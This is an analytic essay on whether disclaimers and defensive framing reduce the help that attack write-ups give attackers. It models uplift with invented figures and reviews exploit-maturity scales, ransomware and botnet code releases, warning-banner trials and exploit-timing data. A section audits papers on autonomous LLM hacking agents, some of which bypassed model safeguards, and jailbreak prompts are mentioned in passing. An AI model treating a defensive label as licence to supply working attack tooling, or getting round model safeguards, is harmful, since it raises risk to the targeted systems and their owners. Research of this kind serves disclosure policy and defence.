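# Does defensive framing of attack write-ups reduce the help they give attackers?

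## What defensive framing can change, and how attacker uplift is counted

An attack write-up is any published text, code or dataset that describes how an attack works. Some cover attacks on software, such as a researcher's account of a flaw in a web server, posted with a script that triggers it. Others cover attacks on AI models, such as a collection of jailbreak prompts, which make a model produce what its safeguards should block. People who publish such material often present it as defensive. They call it a test case, a warning to administrators or the result of a red-team exercise (an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses), or they add that it is for research only.

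The material is dual use, since an administrator can run the script to check whether a server is exposed and an intruder can run it against somebody else's server. The working answer, still to be tested against the evidence, is that defensive wording alone does very little to reduce what the intruder gains. A publisher can reduce that gain by leaving out working code, waiting for a fix or limiting who may read the write-up, but only until attackers can rebuild or obtain what is missing.

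### Wording, content, timing and audience

"Defensive" can describe four different things about a write-up, and authors often change several of them together.

Wording covers the title, tone, stated purpose and any disclaimer, all of which could be removed without changing the technical content. Content consists of the steps the author explains, any accompanying code, and anything added for defenders, such as a detection signature (a rule that lets security software recognise the attack). Timing is the publication date relative to a fix. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the product's maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Audience is who may read the text, which can be everyone or a list of vetted people.

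Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing risky research helps attackers or defenders more, and made nearly the same division. They argue that the effect of a disclosure depends especially on what knowledge the author shares, with whom and when. Presentation comes up once, as a factor in whether would-be attackers will read and understand the text. That role is modest, and presentation meant for defenders can also help attackers, since an explanation clear enough for a busy administrator is clear to them too.

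Distinguishing the four matters because they often occur together. A write-up that is published after the fix, omits working code and carries a disclaimer may well give attackers little help, but nobody could tell from that case whether the disclaimer contributed.

### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is how much a write-up increases an attacker's chance of success or the harm done. Even when an attacker copies published code line by line, the write-up provides uplift only to the extent that, without it, the attacker would have failed, done less damage or never tried.

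Some researchers who study AI misuse use "uplift" for any gain in human performance, while others use it only for gains that create risk. To avoid this ambiguity, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends naming the intervention, outcome, population and counterfactual every time. For an attack write-up, the intervention is the text, the outcome is a successful attack, and the population is a specified group of attackers. The counterfactual is the same attackers with access to everything on the internet except that text.

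Attackers differ too much for a single probability, so the sum runs over groups of them:

U = Σ n × (p₁ − p₀) × h

Here n is the number of attackers in a group, p₀ is each attacker's chance of success without the write-up, p₁ is that chance with it, and h is the harm per success.

The formula simplifies by holding n and h fixed. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) let all the factors vary. They modelled cyber risk as the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage, and compared the result with a baseline in which AI gives no real help. They distinguish "efficacy uplift" (better odds), "volume uplift" (more attacks) and "target uplift" (larger or better-defended victims). They studied help from AI, but a write-up could affect risk in the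 same ways. Their fuller model is the right one for disclaimers, because any disclaimer that works does so by making people give up, which changes n.

Some of these factors are much harder to estimate than others. Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts for figures, and the experts' answers varied far more on quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than on probabilities. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and the same caution applies to any total for U.

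### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures below are invented to show how the sum works and aren't evidence about any real write-up. Each success counts as one unit of harm.

| Group | Attackers | Success without the write-up | Success with it | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 19 |
| Intermediates | 100 | 10% | 30% | 20 |
| Experts | 10 | 80% | 82% | 0.2 |
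| Total | 1,110 | | | 39.2 |

Murray and colleagues treat an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, which they acknowledge is a first approximation. This explains why a novice with a working exploit may still have only a 2% chance of success. Suppose the novice has a 5% chance of building the exploit unaided and a 2% chance of getting everything else right, from finding a target to avoiding detection. The overall chance of success is then 0.1%. Giving the novice the exploit raises the 5% to 100%, but the other steps remain, so the overall chance rises only to 2%.

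Experts gain almost nothing from the text because they could have managed without it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the people who benefit most are in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. When exploit code takes hardly any skill to run, the zone extends down to beginners, which they call the "script kiddie" case. This is theory, and the real pattern may be more complicated. In the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

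If a disclaimer added to the write-up persuades 5% of the novices and intermediates to give up attacking, the remaining 950 novices would have 19 successes and the remaining 95 intermediates would have 28.5. Without the write-up, the two full groups would have had 1 and 10. U is therefore 18 + 18.5 + 0.2, or 36.7.

Suppose instead that the author adds no disclaimer but omits the code, so that novices reach only 0.3% and intermediates 15%. U drops to 2 + 5 + 0.2, or 7.2. A disclaimer would have to turn away 64% of both groups to lower U as much.

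But the 7.2 would rise back towards 39 if one competent reader rebuilt the code from the description and posted it, because the novices and intermediates would then recover most of their odds of success.

Timing and audience affect other terms in the same sum. If half of the vulnerable systems already have the fix on publication day, and attackers pick targets blindly, every probability halves and U falls to 19.6. If vetting keeps the text from nine in ten novices and intermediates, those people keep their earlier odds and U is 4.1, until someone leaks the text. These results depend entirely on the assumptions, so they cannot rank the measures. Ranking them would require finding out how many people a disclaimer deters, how much harder an attack becomes without code, how fast others rebuild the code, how quickly fixes spread and how well restrictions hold.

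### The baseline and the defenders' side

Much of the argument over any particular write-up is about p₀. If attackers already have the knowledge, or could easily work it out, p₀ is close to p₁ and the text adds little. Writers on AI policy call the difference between the two marginal risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an AI model anyone can download adds minimal risk if it only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities, and that most evaluations do not measure against such a baseline. A study without a baseline may be sound in other respects, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) allows, but it cannot demonstrate added risk on its own.

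The baseline is also easy to abuse. Any author can argue that somebody else would have published the same thing next month, which sets p₀ equal to p₁ and reduces the uplift to zero. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument from the decision to publish and have researchers ask which decision they want the whole field to adopt. That seems right for the decision, because ten authors who each assume the other nine will publish anyway can together release a lot of material that none of them feels responsible for. When measuring uplift, however, material that is already public does belong in p₀.

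D is the harm that defenders avert because they read the same text, so the net effect on harm is U − D. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the full write-up lets defenders prevent 60 successful attacks and the version without code lets them prevent 20. The net is then −20.8 for the full version and −12.8 for the trimmed one, so leaving out the code cuts uplift by more than four fifths but increases net harm. A publisher can therefore be right to release working code. But a large D offsets the uplift without reducing it, so a publisher's claim about D doesn't answer a question about U.

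Shevlane and Dafoe list what makes D large or small: whether defenders already knew, whether they can use what they read, how many more people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. By these criteria, D tends to be larger for software flaws, because makers can often write a patch in weeks and send it out over the internet. It tends to be smaller for flaws in locks. In 2003 Matt Blaze published a weakness in master-keyed buildings that let the holder of one ordinary key derive the key to every door. Owners had no simple, complete remedy except giving up master keys, and somebody would have had to change the locks by hand.

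### The ladder from advisory to packaged tool

A write-up raises p₁ more when it leaves less work to the reader. Security practitioners roughly distinguish four levels, from the most work left to the least. An advisory identifies the flawed product, the affected versions and the severity of the flaw, usually with a CVE number, which refers to the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. A proof of concept is code that shows the flaw is real, but it often isn't ready for use in an attack. A working exploit reliably takes advantage of the flaw on real systems. A packaged tool puts that exploit into software that people can use without understanding the flaw.

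The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity score, has long had grades that roughly match these rungs. The table pairs the rungs with the older grades, listed in CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity*, and with the grades that the current version, 4.0, gives a flaw with no reported attacks.

| Rung | Older CVSS grade | What the reader still has to supply | CVSS 4.0 grade |
|---|---|---|---|
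| Advisory | Unproven | The exploit itself | Unreported |
| Proof of concept | Proof-of-Concept | Substantial modification by a skilled attacker | Proof-of-Concept |
| Working exploit | Functional | Little for the exploit, which works in most situations | Proof-of-Concept |
| Packaged tool | High | Almost nothing | Attacked |

The standard also explains why moving up the scale matters. NIST's *The Common Vulnerability Scoring System and Its Applicability to Federal Agency Systems*, a guide to version 2 from the US standards institute, says that easy-to-use public exploit code increases the number of potential attackers by adding unskilled ones. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the version 4.0 specification from the association of incident-response teams that owns the score, keeps that sentence and extends it to exploitation instructions. Each step up the scale therefore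 raises p₁ for the least skilled attackers, who outnumber the skilled ones. The effect compounds at the top of the scale. In a 2018 article on exploit economics for USENIX, the computing association, Luca Allodi called off-the-shelf attack tools a "multiplier factor" because many attackers share one piece of engineering.

A write-up can get the top grade without containing any code. The older "High" grade also applies when a flaw can be triggered by hand, without an exploit, and the details are widely available. A plain description of such a flaw is enough to carry out the attack, so leaving out the script withholds nothing important. Jailbreak prompts are much the same, since the text is what the attacker uses.

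Readers of exploit data need to check which scale the compilers used, because the same packaged attack can be on the top step of one scale and the middle step of another. CVSS 4.0 dropped the older measure of how good the exploit code is and, as the vulnerability database VulDB explains, put the emphasis on exploit activity. It grades a flaw "Attacked", its top step, if a toolkit for it exists, even when nobody has reported an attack. CERT/CC maintains a separate three-step scale, on which a module in Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made attacks for security testing, counts as a public proof of concept, the middle step. When nobody has entered a grade, CVSS 4.0 scores the flaw as if attackers have a functional exploit, although FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* puts the share of CVEs with known exploits at three to five per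 cent.

None of these scales measures the author's purpose, so a script gets the same mark whether it is labelled "for education" or "for sale".

### Which information hazards wording could affect

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards by how the information travels.

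A data hazard lies in specifics, such as a blueprint or the genetic sequence of a pathogen. Exploit code belongs here. An idea hazard needs no specifics: the general idea may be all that a well-prepared person requires, and sometimes the mere demonstration that a thing is possible is enough. A template hazard comes from an example that others copy, as with a bad role model or an organisation's way of working. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a particularly potent possibility, even one already in the open literature, because an adversary faces a long search through the possible ways of doing harm and the pointer shortens it. An evocation hazard depends on the manner of telling: a vivid account can set off mental processes that dry prose leaves dormant. (Bostrom has a sixth type, the signaling hazard, which concerns what a communication reveals about its sender and matters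 less here.)

Changing the wording of a write-up doesn't remove the data, and usually doesn't remove the idea either. If the example is still there, readers can also still copy it as a template. Wording could plausibly lower uplift through attention and evocation, because a flat title might draw fewer idle readers than a boastful one, and a sober account might excite fewer of them.

Defensive framing could also increase the help a write-up gives attackers. Bostrom observes that the better defenders focus their discussion on their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary. A warning that a flaw is critical, widespread and easy to exploit helps defenders decide what to patch first, and it helps attackers choose a target equally well. Conspicuous secrecy can also backfire, since an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable.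 Bostrom catalogues hazards without estimating how common or serious each one is. His catalogue therefore gives reasons to expect that wording has a small effect, which could help or hinder attackers, but the size of that effect still has to be measured.

### What a decisive experiment would look like

To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher would prepare two versions of one write-up with identical technical content and code, one with a warning, a stated defensive purpose and a disclaimer, and one without them. The researcher would group participants by skill and, within each group, randomly assign them to receive one of the versions or neither. Those who receive neither would provide the baseline success rate, p₀. Everyone would then try to break into a copy of the vulnerable system in a closed laboratory. Apart from luck, any difference in success between the two versions would come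 from the wording. By also removing the code from half the copies of each version, the researcher could measure the effect of content in the same units.

Measuring only the final success rate would discard much of the information about uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift is clearly defined only once the researcher specifies the actor, motive and resources. It recommends taking several measurements at key points along the task. For write-ups, those might be whether a participant attempts the attack, whether the code runs, and whether the attack reaches its goal.

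Trials of roughly this design have tested AI assistance. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, some with language models and the internet and others with the internet alone. The organisers issued the devices, used firewalls to block AI tools for the internet-only group, and barred that group from posting questions or asking for outside help. An experiment on write-ups would need the same care to keep copies of the text from its control group.

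Such a trial would also need many participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, began with invitations to more than 7,000 people and ended with 527 usable red teams. For the intermediates in the invented example, detecting the effect of losing the code, a fall from 30% to 15%, would take about 120 participants per group, given the customary 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. Detecting the effect of the disclaimer, a fall from 30% to 28.5%, would take about 14,400 per group. Even with all 527 teams split into two equal groups, a trial could not reliably detect a drop smaller than one from 30% to about 20%. A small study that finds no effect of wording therefore rules out a large effect but not a small one.

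Realism is the harder problem. Recruits in an authorised experiment have permission to attack, so a disclaimer that appeals to conscience or the law gives them no reason to stop. Researchers can use such an experiment to test whether wording changes what readers manage to do, but it is poorly suited to testing whether wording deters them from trying. Studying real attackers could test deterrence, but they aren't randomly assigned write-ups to read, and authors who write careful disclaimers may also be the ones who withhold code and wait for the patch. Comparing published write-ups therefore isolates the effect of wording only if their content, timing and audience match.

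## Disclaimers, labels and stated purpose

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether defensive framing reduces the help that attack write-ups give attackers. The evidence comes from surveys of what authors write, from code that criminals reused despite its label, and from trials in which researchers showed warnings to people who had just broken into a computer.

### Naming the danger and acting on it

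Researchers working on autonomous hacking agents often acknowledge the danger but rarely act on it. In these programs, a language model chooses and carries out the steps of an attack, so anyone who obtains the program can use it against a new target. In *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2026), Happe and Cito collected 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 whose main contribution was such an agent. They found 35 through Scopus, a database of published research, and 19 more among preprints that cite two early papers in the field.

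Each paper was scored on eleven dimensions. These came partly from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research, and partly from the 2026 rules of the main security conferences.

| Dimension | What the authors of the 54 papers reported |
|---|---|
| Ethics section | 37% had a titled section; 31% made ethical remarks elsewhere |
| Stakeholders and benefits | All named somebody who benefits; 56% named two or more groups |
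| Impact and trade-off | 44% gave good and bad consequences; 7% weighed them and explained going ahead |
| Dual use | 57% mentioned it |
| Future models | 17% considered them; 4% noted that they would make misuse worse |
| Protecting the experiment | 91% described at least one safeguard |
| Ethics review | 17% might have needed one and mentioned none |
| Disclosing new vulnerabilities | One paper reported any, and its authors told the maker |
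| Disclosing bypassed model safeguards | 17% bypassed safeguards; none reported telling the model's provider |
| Release | 39% released code; 11% printed the attack prompts only; 7% withheld or restricted code for security; 43% did not say |
| Advice for defenders | 7% gave advice specific to AI attackers; 24% gave generic advice |

57% of the papers acknowledge dual use, but only 15% report a concrete measure against misuse, meaning disclosing a vulnerability or bypass, restricting access, or giving advice aimed specifically at AI-driven attacks. Including general advice on hardening a system raises the figure to 33%. Nearly all the papers describe safeguards such as running the agent in a sealed-off environment, but these protect the researchers' own laboratory and do nothing to prevent misuse by someone who downloads the agent later.

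An explicitly defensive purpose was also uncommon. Only 15% of the papers justified the work by the need to prepare defenders, while 72% justified it by the shortage of human testers or the wish to make security testing available to more people.

Among authors who acknowledged dual use, 52% offered some countermeasure, general or concrete, against 9% of the rest. For concrete countermeasures alone, the shares were 23% (seven papers out of 31) and 4% (one out of 23), which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.12). Happe and Cito write that the difference "disappears", but that is too strong, because the ratio is still about five to one, close to the ratio for countermeasures of any kind. The sample is too small to settle whether authors who acknowledge dual use are more likely to offer concrete countermeasures. Even among those who acknowledged it, 77% reported none.

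Papers that warn about misuse are, if anything, more likely to come with attack material. Authors released code or prompts with 19 of the 31 papers that mention dual use and with 8 of the 23 that don't. With so few papers, the difference could be due to chance. It may also arise because people who publish a working tool have more reason to discuss its misuse. Either way, a warning is poor evidence that the author has withheld anything.

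Happe and Cito could score only what authors reported, so their audit missed anyone who withheld code for safety reasons without saying so. Their most charitable reading treats every unreleased agent as a precaution, counts generic advice, and takes laboratory safeguards as a sign of awareness. On that reading, 70% of the papers had some safety measure and 96% showed awareness of the danger. Happe and Cito also co-wrote five of the 54 papers they audited. The most important limit for the question of uplift is that they did not investigate whether any attacker had used one of the agents.

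### The 2026 ethics rules

Security conferences have begun to require authors to write about ethics. One reason is that publication can help malicious actors by disclosing tools, methods or vulnerabilities, as *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) explains.

Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six conferences. The USENIX Security Symposium and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy required an ethics section in every paper. The ACM's CCS conference required one only for papers with potential ethical concerns, according to the *Call for Papers* from SIGSAC, the ACM's security group. NDSS told authors to anticipate harm from both the research and its publication. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS, the European and Asian offshoots of the IEEE symposium and CCS, covered ethics in a sentence or two. All six reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds.

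USENIX had the most detailed rules. It asked for an appendix of up to one page in which authors had to identify everyone the research or its publication might affect, list the harms they had and had not mitigated, and explain why they decided both to do the work and to publish it. The chairs could reject a paper unread if the appendix was missing or inadequate. According to the guidelines, the most ethical course is sometimes not to publish.

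Happe and Cito nevertheless expect papers to keep acknowledging dangers without reducing them, because an author can satisfy most of these rules by describing the danger well. USENIX, for example, accepted a list of unmitigated harms. The rules that require action seldom apply to hacking agents, because a test in an isolated laboratory with no human participants doesn't usually trigger an ethics review, and an agent that automates known attacks reveals no new vulnerability to disclose. An author could therefore comply and still post the working agent. Happe and Cito want the rules to include direct questions about release conditions and advice for defenders.

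This is a prediction, since most of the 54 papers predate the rules, but some early evidence supports it. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues analysed 99 calls for papers and interviewed 20 security researchers. When USENIX first made the section compulsory, in 2025, the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. Two junior researchers said they copied stock sentences from other papers or had a language model write the text. But more than half of the interviewees said writing the section had helped them reflect on their work, and one said they had thought more about ethics for that conference than for any other.

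USENIX no longer requires an ethics appendix for its 2027 conference, though it strongly encourages one. It still requires an appendix about openness, and it accepts papers on the condition that authors release any code and data that can be made public, except material that adversaries could use. Authors must therefore explain why they withhold attack code, but they don't have to explain why they release it unless a reviewer asks.

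### Hidden Tear

In August 2015 Utku Sen, a security researcher in Turkey, published the source code of Hidden Tear on GitHub. Hidden Tear was ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment for the key. It was one person's demonstration, unlike the professional attack tools that companies maintain for testing defences. Sen attached a disclaimer stressing that the code was strictly educational, as Tripwire's *Hidden Tear Project* recounts, but criminals used it anyway. Tripwire judged that anyone with basic programming skills could run an extortion campaign with it, so the people who gained from it were far less skilled than expert malware writers.

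By early 2016 researchers at the security company Kaspersky Lab had found about two dozen spin-offs, the trade publication SecurityWeek reported. Others, including families known as Magic, Linux.Encoder and Cryptear.B, had already appeared, built from Hidden Tear or from EDA2, a more capable successor that Sen had also published. Trend Micro's *New Open Source Ransomware Based on Hidden Tear and EDA2* describes two more, one of which, called FSociety, copied Sen's code closely. Sen's original encrypted only the files in a test folder on the desktop. FSociety looked for a folder of the same name and encrypted nothing if it didn't find one. Its maker may not have finished it, but the limit in the code kept the program from encrypting other files as long as nobody edited that line.

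Sen had also expected misuse and left a weakness in the encryption. When criminals built Cryptear.B from his code, he used the weakness against them and said he had broken its encryption, according to SecurityWeek's *Encryption Flaw Used to Crack Cryptear Ransomware*. Victims of such a copy had a chance of recovering their files without paying. The disclaimer could work only by changing the mind of a criminal who read it, while the weakness also worked against criminals who ignored the disclaimer, as long as they didn't notice the weakness. It reduced the harm from each infection but did not make infections less likely.

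Even that protection could fail. One group introduced an encryption mistake that SecurityWeek warned might make victims' files unrecoverable despite Sen's backdoor. Other attackers removed the backdoor from the code, according to an entry in WatchGuard's *Ransomware* catalogue. EDA2 encrypted the file key with a second method, as criminals often do to stop victims and researchers from writing a decryption tool. Sen took the code down after malware makers blackmailed him, but other people had already copied it to their own repositories, and attackers kept using variants. WatchGuard notes that he later apologised.

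Hidden Tear is good evidence that a disclaimer does not stop determined criminals, but much weaker evidence about its effect on everyone else. The spin-offs reveal only people the disclaimer failed to deter, because anyone it deterred left no trace. The spin-offs also don't directly measure how much Hidden Tear helped attackers, since some of their makers would presumably have found or bought other ransomware.

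### The Mirai label

The label on the Mirai code is even harder to draw conclusions from. Mirai was a botnet, a network of hijacked devices such as cameras and home routers, which its operators used to overwhelm websites with traffic. At the end of September 2016, one operator, using the name Anna-senpai, posted the source code on a hacking forum. A security researcher then put a copy on GitHub and described it as being for research and for developing indicators of compromise, the traces that show defenders a device is infected. Many variants appeared over the following years.

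The variants aren't evidence that the label failed, because the code was circulating among hackers before the labelled copy existed, and nothing in a variant shows where its author got the source. They do show that releasing the code gave attackers something to build on, but not that the GitHub copy added to this, that its description put anybody off, or that a sterner description would have led fewer people to misuse the code.

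### Warning banners on decoy computers

Criminologists have run experiments that come closer. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), Maimon, Alper and colleagues set up decoy computers for intruders to break into. Once inside, intruders saw either a warning that such activity was illegal and open to prosecution, or no message. The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions. The second used 502 computers and recorded 3,768. The first ran for two months and the second for six, according to Maimon's slides on the project, *Evidence Based Cyber Security*.

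The banner significantly shortened intrusions, but it did not make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of intrusions. On repeat visits, the effect was weaker on computers with a fast connection, perhaps because those were more valuable to the intruder. In the uplift formula, the banner did not change the number of successful attacks but may have lowered the harm from each, if harm grows with the time an intruder spends inside. An intruder who needs only a few minutes can still finish before leaving early.

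Later trials varied the message. Jones (2014), in *The Restrictive Deterrent Effect of Warning Messages*, tested a moral appeal, a legal warning and a vague threat against no message. Intruders who saw the moral appeal were less likely to type any commands, and typed fewer. The legal warning and the vague threat made no significant difference. This casts some doubt on the earlier finding, which was based on a legal warning banner.

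In *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages*, Howell, Maimon and colleagues (2017) reanalyzed the same data, from 295 decoys on a Chinese university's network. Intruders broke in 1,548 times and typed at least one command in 478 of those break-ins. Only 81 of the 478 were in the moral-appeal group, compared with 130 to 135 in each of the other groups. Random assignment should have made the groups about equal at the start, so this fits Jones's result.

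Howell and colleagues tested whether a warning made intruders check sooner whether anybody was watching, and found almost no effect. Only one of 36 comparisons between a warning and no warning was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two on average. They suggest this may be because some intruders could not read the message, some attacked several machines and saw more than one message, or those most open to deterrence typed nothing and so dropped out of the sample.

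Results for other messages and behaviour are just as uneven. Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, tested a notice saying the system was under surveillance. By Howell and colleagues' account, it made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first visits and during later visits. According to a summary on the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Maimon* page, however, a warning banner had no effect on how much intruders with administrator access moved around the system in a trial with 300 internet addresses and 16 conditions.

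Intruders reacted more strongly to signs that someone could act against them. In another experiment that Maimon describes, with 251 computers, machines on which an administrator appeared to be logged in averaged 4.3 intrusions, compared with 18.5 on machines where nobody did. The apparent presence of an ordinary user did not reduce intrusions (23.8). The slides give only the averages, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the difference from the 2014 banner's effect is large.

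In one group of 190 machines, intruders tried to cover their tracks on 78% of those with both a surveillance notice and monitoring software, compared with 57% of those with neither. A believable warning can evidently make intruders more careful without making them leave.

### How far a banner resembles a disclaimer

Banners and disclaimers are both text that leaves the reader's abilities unchanged, and both work only if the reader cares what they say. The banner trials deserve some weight because they are the only ones here in which researchers randomised such text among real intruders. However, banners and disclaimers differ in at least four ways, and these differences don't all support the same conclusion.

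The intruders saw the banner only after breaking in, so it reached only people who had already decided to attack. A disclaimer can also reach people who are merely curious, and it might work better on them. But a banner comes from the machine's owner, who may be watching and could call the police, whereas a write-up's author usually doesn't know who is reading and can't catch them. The banner also appears on the machine every time, while anyone who copies published code can delete the disclaimer and pass on the rest. The trials measured what people did inside a decoy but didn't record whether they went on to attack elsewhere, which is what matters for uplift.

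Two experiments with other groups suggest how a warning can affect people before they commit themselves. The only experiment on pornography in *Factsheet Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021), a review by the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, found that banners with a deterrent message halved visits to a site offering "barely legal" content.

Silic and Back, in *Deterrent Effects of Warnings on User's Behavior in Preventing Malicious Software Use* (2017), offered a free program for editing PDF files and showed people one of three warnings, or none, when they first opened it. With no warning, 10% quit. A mild recommendation to stop raised that to 34%, a message about legal sanctions and monitoring to 44%, and a message that the program could wipe the user's hard disk to 63%. These were ordinary users of a harmless program who had agreed to take part in a study. The most effective warning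 also described a danger to the users themselves, which a disclaimer on attack code cannot do because the code endangers somebody else.

### The case for stating a purpose

Defenders of disclaimers and ethics statements mostly argue that these affect authors, not that criminals will obey them. Most of the researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed thought ethics rules were meant to raise awareness within the profession, and some thought written statements help a growing field agree on norms. An author who has to write down who might misuse a tool may decide to hold back the code or warn the affected product's maker first. The statement would then reduce the help attackers get, but only by changing what is published or when. The figures on hacking agents are consistent with this effect but don't establish it.

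Stated purpose can also matter in law. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (2001) requires countries to criminalise distributing tools meant for computer crime, but exempts distribution for other purposes, such as authorised testing. A published statement is some evidence of the author's intent, though a court may well give more weight to the author's behaviour. This protects honest researchers, which may be reason enough to write a disclaimer. The effect on attackers is indirect at best, and disclaimers could help them if authors who feel legally safer release more.

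The argument most relevant to uplift is that framing affects who is attracted to a tool. A tool advertised for revenge or easy money presumably attracts people whom a sober research label would not, and the moral appeal in Jones's experiment suggests that even some active intruders respond to tone. Suppose a disclaimer halved the number of novices in the invented example from the previous section, matching the effect on visits to the pornography site, and had no effect on anyone else. Uplift would fall from 39.2 to 29.2. That reduction is well worth the effort of adding a paragraph, but leaving out the code would reduce uplift much further, to 7.2.

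There is no evidence that a disclaimer on attack code comes close to halving the number of novices, and it might attract some. Howell and colleagues cite earlier research in which warning signs increased petty crimes such as pickpocketing, apparently because they acted as advertisements.

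## Published exploit code and exploitation rates

There is much more evidence on published exploit code than on disclaimers, because archives record when code appears and security sensors record attacks. The studies compare flaws with public exploit code to flaws without it. None recorded whether authors presented their code as defensive or described it neutrally, so the results are evidence about the effects of content and timing, but not of wording.

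### Early counts of attacks

Brian Martin, a security engineer, made one of the early comparisons in *A Note on Security Disclosures* (2000), which sets the release dates of eight exploits against daily counts of defaced web pages from November 1998 to September 2000. Defacements usually rose after a release, though sometimes only weeks later, a delay Martin attributed to early versions of the code being hard to get working. He picked the eight cases because they stood out, and defacements of Windows servers were increasing anyway, both of which weaken the comparison. He also pointed out that people who hold unpublished exploits avoid defacing websites because that would draw attention, so his data miss many attacks made before a release.

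He also noticed attackers switching targets, which most later studies cannot detect. After two exploits for Unix systems came out in the summer of 2000, defacements of Linux servers rose and defacements of Windows NT servers fell, as groups that had mainly attacked Windows switched to Linux. Some attacks on the newly published flaws therefore replaced attacks the same people would have made elsewhere. A study that counts only attacks on the published flaw will overstate uplift.

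Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used decoy computers to compare attacks on secret, published and patched flaws. Patched flaws drew the most attacks on average, and attacks spiked when a vendor patched a previously unpublished flaw. A patch can evidently inform attackers even without a published exploit, because it shows them what the vendor changed. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched security records from 11 million computers for attacks on 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. After disclosure, attack volume grew by up to 100,000 times. Both studies concern disclosure in general, and neither isolates the effect of exploit code.

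### The Kenna and Cyentia data

The fullest evidence on exploit code comes from *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020) and *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021), two reports by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. Kenna Security commissioned both and supplied most of the data. Kenna sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, so it had an interest in showing that exploit code predicts attacks, but no obvious stake in whether publishing code before a patch is harmful.

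More than 18,000 flaws were published in 2019, and Volume 6 examined 473 of them that attackers had exploited by mid-2020. Volume 7 covered 59,695 CVEs published from 2017 to 2020, and added scan and repair records for 13 million machines at nearly 500 organisations. The exploitation data came from Fortinet, a security company whose devices guard many networks, and from several threat-intelligence and malware-analysis services.

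Cyentia counted everything from a proof of concept to a finished attack as exploit code, which combines the top three levels of the scale from advisory to packaged tool. An author therefore cannot use the results to judge whether a rough proof of concept is safer to publish than a polished one.

Exploitation in the wild meant attacks that sensors detected or that analysts inferred from malware. A sensor can record an attempt even when the target doesn't run the vulnerable product, and some detections come from authorised red-team exercises, according to volume 6. The "activity" figures are therefore closer to a count of attempts than of successful break-ins, and they don't measure harm.

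### Code published before the patch

Both reports examined whether it matters if exploit code comes out before the patch. In volume 6, exploitation came an average of 47 days earlier when the code came out first. Attackers then had the advantage over defenders for 12 of the 15 months studied, compared with nine months for all exploited flaws. In volume 7, which covered more flaws and a longer period, exploitation came an average of 98 days earlier, with a median of 90.

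The 98 days is the average gap between two curves of cumulative attack activity. It measures how far the attacks as a whole moved, which may differ from the change in the date of the first attack. Cyentia's own summary of volume 7 still says that exploitation "starts" 98 days earlier, and Help Net Security, in *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, called the 47 days a head start. The gap between the curves also widens over time, as the report points out, so a longer study will produce a larger number even if attackers behave the same way.

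The 98-day figure has a further problem, because Cyentia measured time from the release of the patch. Suppose attackers always begin 30 days after exploit code appears. If one maker releases its patch on the same day as the code and another releases its patch three months later, attacks on the second product will appear to come three months earlier, although the attackers were no faster. The shift is real for administrators, who face attacks with no patch to install, but it is weaker evidence than it appears that the code sped attackers up.

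Volume 6 offered three possible explanations for the shift, and volume 7 tested them.

The repair records don't support the idea that early code helps defenders by convincing makers and administrators that a flaw is real, so that they fix it sooner. Organisations took a mean of 63 days to repair flaws whose code preceded the patch and 53 days to repair the others. Closing half of all instances took 112 days for the first group and 97 for the second. The ten-day difference in means doesn't show that early code slows repairs, because Cyentia counted from the CVE's publication. Administrators can't install a patch that doesn't exist yet, so any flaw with a late patch will look slow. Volume 7 also concludes that early code does little to speed up the release of patches, but these figures measure only how quickly organisations applied fixes.

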